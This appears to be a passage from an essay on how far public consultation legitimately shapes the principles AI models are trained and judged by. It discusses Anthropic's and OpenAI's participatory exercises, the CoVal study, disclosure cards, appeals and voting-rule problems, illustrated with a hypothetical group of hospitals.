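In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own using Polis, an online platform that sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote. The organisers removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and kept those with broad support across the groups. These became a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI model uses to judge another model's answers during training.

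Anthropic trained one model on this list and a baseline model on a list its own staff had written. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the model trained on the public's list showed less bias than the baseline on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

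These results are good, but they measure the content of the decision, not the legitimacy of the public's procedure, which would have been the same if the model had turned out more biased. The rule for choosing statements also favoured agreement, so it excluded principles that split the opinion groups, and the list gave the least guidance on the disputes where the choice of reference matters most. Anthropic still controlled the training and decided how to use the result. It later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models.

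OpenAI's exercise two years later concerned the Model Spec, a document already in use that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, and a third of the participants were in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each person reviewed five to 20 prompts chosen by the researchers, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

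The 80% figure doesn't measure how many people endorse the Spec. The average would be 80% if everyone agreed with four in five rankings, or if four in five people agreed with every ranking and the rest agreed with none. The model that produced the rankings had been trained partly on earlier human preferences, which could have raised the agreement, and OpenAI says the results depend on which model does the ranking.

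Researchers and a second language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It also said that changes were less likely to be adopted the higher they stood in the Spec's order of authority. Users can already override many of the lower rules, for example by asking for a different tone, so public input had the least influence over the rules that users can't override. OpenAI defends this by saying that participants judged single answers and couldn't see risks such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair reason not to let the survey decide such rules, but it is also a reason to give the next participants more information and time.

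*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows how much happens between asking people what they want and reporting it. It used criteria for good answers that participants had written and rated. Language models first removed criteria that seemed unclear, irrelevant, contradictory or "excessively subjective". Some were useless, such as "+1", but "subjective" is a risky reason to discard an opinion about values. The researchers acknowledge that the models' quirks may have affected these decisions. They published a full set of criteria and a shorter core set, but made both after the models had removed criteria, so comparing the two doesn't show what was removed.

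The core set contains up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted relevant Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked, and the core set includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core set often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

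The researchers' scoring rule for the full set also favours the criteria they supplied. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Everyone who saw the prompt could rate the supplied criteria, but a criterion written by a participant had only one rater, its author. With 16 raters, a supplied criterion counts twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average rating. This is a sensible precaution against one person's whim, but it also gives the researchers more influence over the result.

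### Who writes the Model Spec

OpenAI's staff still decide what goes into its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one of several inputs. OpenAI argues that even very capable models need written rules, because intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make between values, and because people can debate a published rule.

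OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026 that organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

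Broad values are easier for the public to discuss than hundreds of detailed rules, but they leave more to interpretation. For example, one new default in OpenAI's Model Spec is for models to follow relevant social norms, and people may disagree about which norms are relevant. Examples can narrow the interpretations, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the company wants in difficult cases. He otherwise considers the new version similar to the old one, which he calls a solid document.

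*Bringing AI participation down to scale* found the same weakness in projects that answered OpenAI's earlier call for public input. Most teams tried to produce general principles, but it is often unclear whether an answer upholds a principle or what to do when two principles conflict. If the public writes "be fair" and the company decides which answers are fair, the company still sets most of the reference.

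MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises an article in which Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to give morally controversial outputs enough evidential support or political legitimacy. An older criticism by Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban planning, also applies. In 1969 she ranked consultation well below shared power because officials can ignore what they hear.

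Defenders can reply that consulting people is better than not consulting them, and that both companies published enough for outsiders to criticise. OpenAI lists doubts about legitimacy among the limits of its survey. Making the results binding would not have helped, because a thousand English readers who chose to take part have no better claim than a company to govern everyone else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a position between the two sides. It proposes drawing principles from fair social deliberation, acknowledges that developers' early choices matter a great deal, and expresses hope that fairer ways to participate will develop.

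### Safeguards

Disclosure comes first because people can't challenge a reference they don't know about. Naggita and LaChance propose a documentation card for data values. It lists the data being valued, the valuation method, the performance measure, the evaluation data, the results and the intended use, and includes a flowchart showing when the valuation took place. Their sample card, for handwritten digits from Dutch utility maps, gives the source of the 400 evaluation records. In that example, discarding the lowest-valued fifth of the data removed a disproportionate number of 3s, 4s, 5s and 6s and lowered accuracy, so they advise against using the method for this purpose.

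That is useful, because a buyer who saw only the scores would have missed it. For contested judgements, a card should also state who gave the reference answers, who chose those people and whom the checks removed. But disclosure doesn't give anyone the power to change the reference, and Naggita and LaChance expect it will be hard to get people to adopt and follow the standard. The card may also have to describe the test records without revealing them, so that contributors can't tailor their data to match them.

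If evaluators report results by group, such as a score on each group's validation data, a badly served group has evidence for its complaint. Hitzig and colleagues similarly recommend that when opinions are split, results be reported under alternative weightings or for separate subgroups. But a group the evaluator hasn't listed gets no result, so outsiders need a way to propose new groups.

Shared control of the evaluation set gives contributors actual power, but how much each one has depends on the voting rule. Majority rule would let three of the five hospitals give the other two no weight, while unanimity would let any hospital that liked the existing set block every change. The hospitals could instead guarantee each member a minimum share and vote on the rest. Suppose one hospital's data scores 0.5 on its own patients and −0.1 on everyone else's. With a guaranteed share of 10%, its overall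 score is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.04. The score would be positive only if the share were above one sixth. A guaranteed share therefore doesn't protect a hospital's vote if votes depend on scores, so it is safer to keep votes and scores separate.

Appeals help guard against evaluators removing their critics if contributors can challenge the standard itself as well as how it was applied. An annotator may say, "You recorded my answer wrongly", or "Your answer key is wrong about people like me". A body that hears only the first complaint will apply the evaluator's reference more accurately but won't question it. To make the second complaint, the annotator needs to see at least the kind of item in dispute, and needs a reviewer who doesn't work for the evaluator and wasn't chosen for agreeing with it. Careless contributors and saboteurs will appeal too, which takes time. A project can limit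 repeated appeals on the same point, but it shouldn't bar people from appealing because of low scores.

Scheduled revision helps because views and models change, and because an evaluator who can choose the date may keep postponing it. The hospitals could let their reference expire after two years unless they vote to renew it. For that vote, they should recruit some new reviewers who never went through the old quality checks, or it will have the same flaw as the panel's. Keeping old versions public also helps reviewers. Mowshowitz, for example, reviewed OpenAI's October revision by comparing its text with the previous version. But contributors can't plan if the standard changes too often.

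### Choosing the voters and the options

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use voting theory to combine people's conflicting judgements. The theory can show, for example, which voting rules reward dishonesty and which change their result when someone adds a near-copy of an option. But somebody must choose the voters and the options before a voting rule can be applied.

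Suppose one of the five hospitals has 60% of the patients, and the hospitals vote on whether to weight the validation set by number of patients or give each hospital an equal share. With one vote per hospital, equal shares win by four to one. If votes are proportional to patients, the large hospital carries patient weighting by 60% to 40%. Each way of counting votes leads to the matching way of weighting data, so the hospitals would have the same dispute over how to count the votes.

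Control of the agenda can matter just as much. Suppose three hospitals must choose between references A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The chair can therefore decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes. If A faces B first and the winner faces the remaining option, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A win, and starting with A against C makes B win.

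Voting on the electorate or the agenda would require another electorate and another agenda. The political theorist Frederick Whelan pointed out in 1983 that a democracy can't decide democratically who belongs to its people in the first place. Including everyone affected doesn't solve this, because, as Robert Goodin argued in 2007, who is affected depends partly on what the voters decide. If the hospitals agree to sell their model abroad, that decision will affect foreign patients who had no vote in it.

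A procedure can be legitimate even if no earlier legitimate procedure chose it; otherwise no court, parliament or club could ever be legitimate. It therefore makes sense to accept a provisional starting point and judge it by whether the people it leaves out can learn how the reference was set, take objections to someone independent of the evaluator, and have a real chance of changing both the reference and the procedure. LaCroix similarly recommends building systems that people can contest and correct, instead of hoping for complete agreement on values.

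The hospitals can also try several defensible ways of counting votes. If every method produces the same reference, they don't need to choose between methods. In the example the methods produce different references, so neither side can claim that its result is what the hospitals want. The hospitals could adopt a compromise for a year, such as weights halfway between the two proposals, and record that they haven't settled the question.

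The weakness of this answer is that those already inside may control the revisions. American women campaigned for decades before legislatures made up almost entirely of men approved the amendment that gave them a national right to vote in 1920. Courts, regulators and parliaments can reduce this dependence on insiders, because a company doesn't choose their members and they can require it to disclose its reference or hear appeals. But their electorates seldom include a model's foreign users, so they can't fully represent everyone affected either.

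Being able to revise the reference later also does little for a patient who dies before the next vote. When a mistake could cause irreversible harm, the people at risk need a say before the model is deployed, and an independent reviewer needs the power to block deployment.
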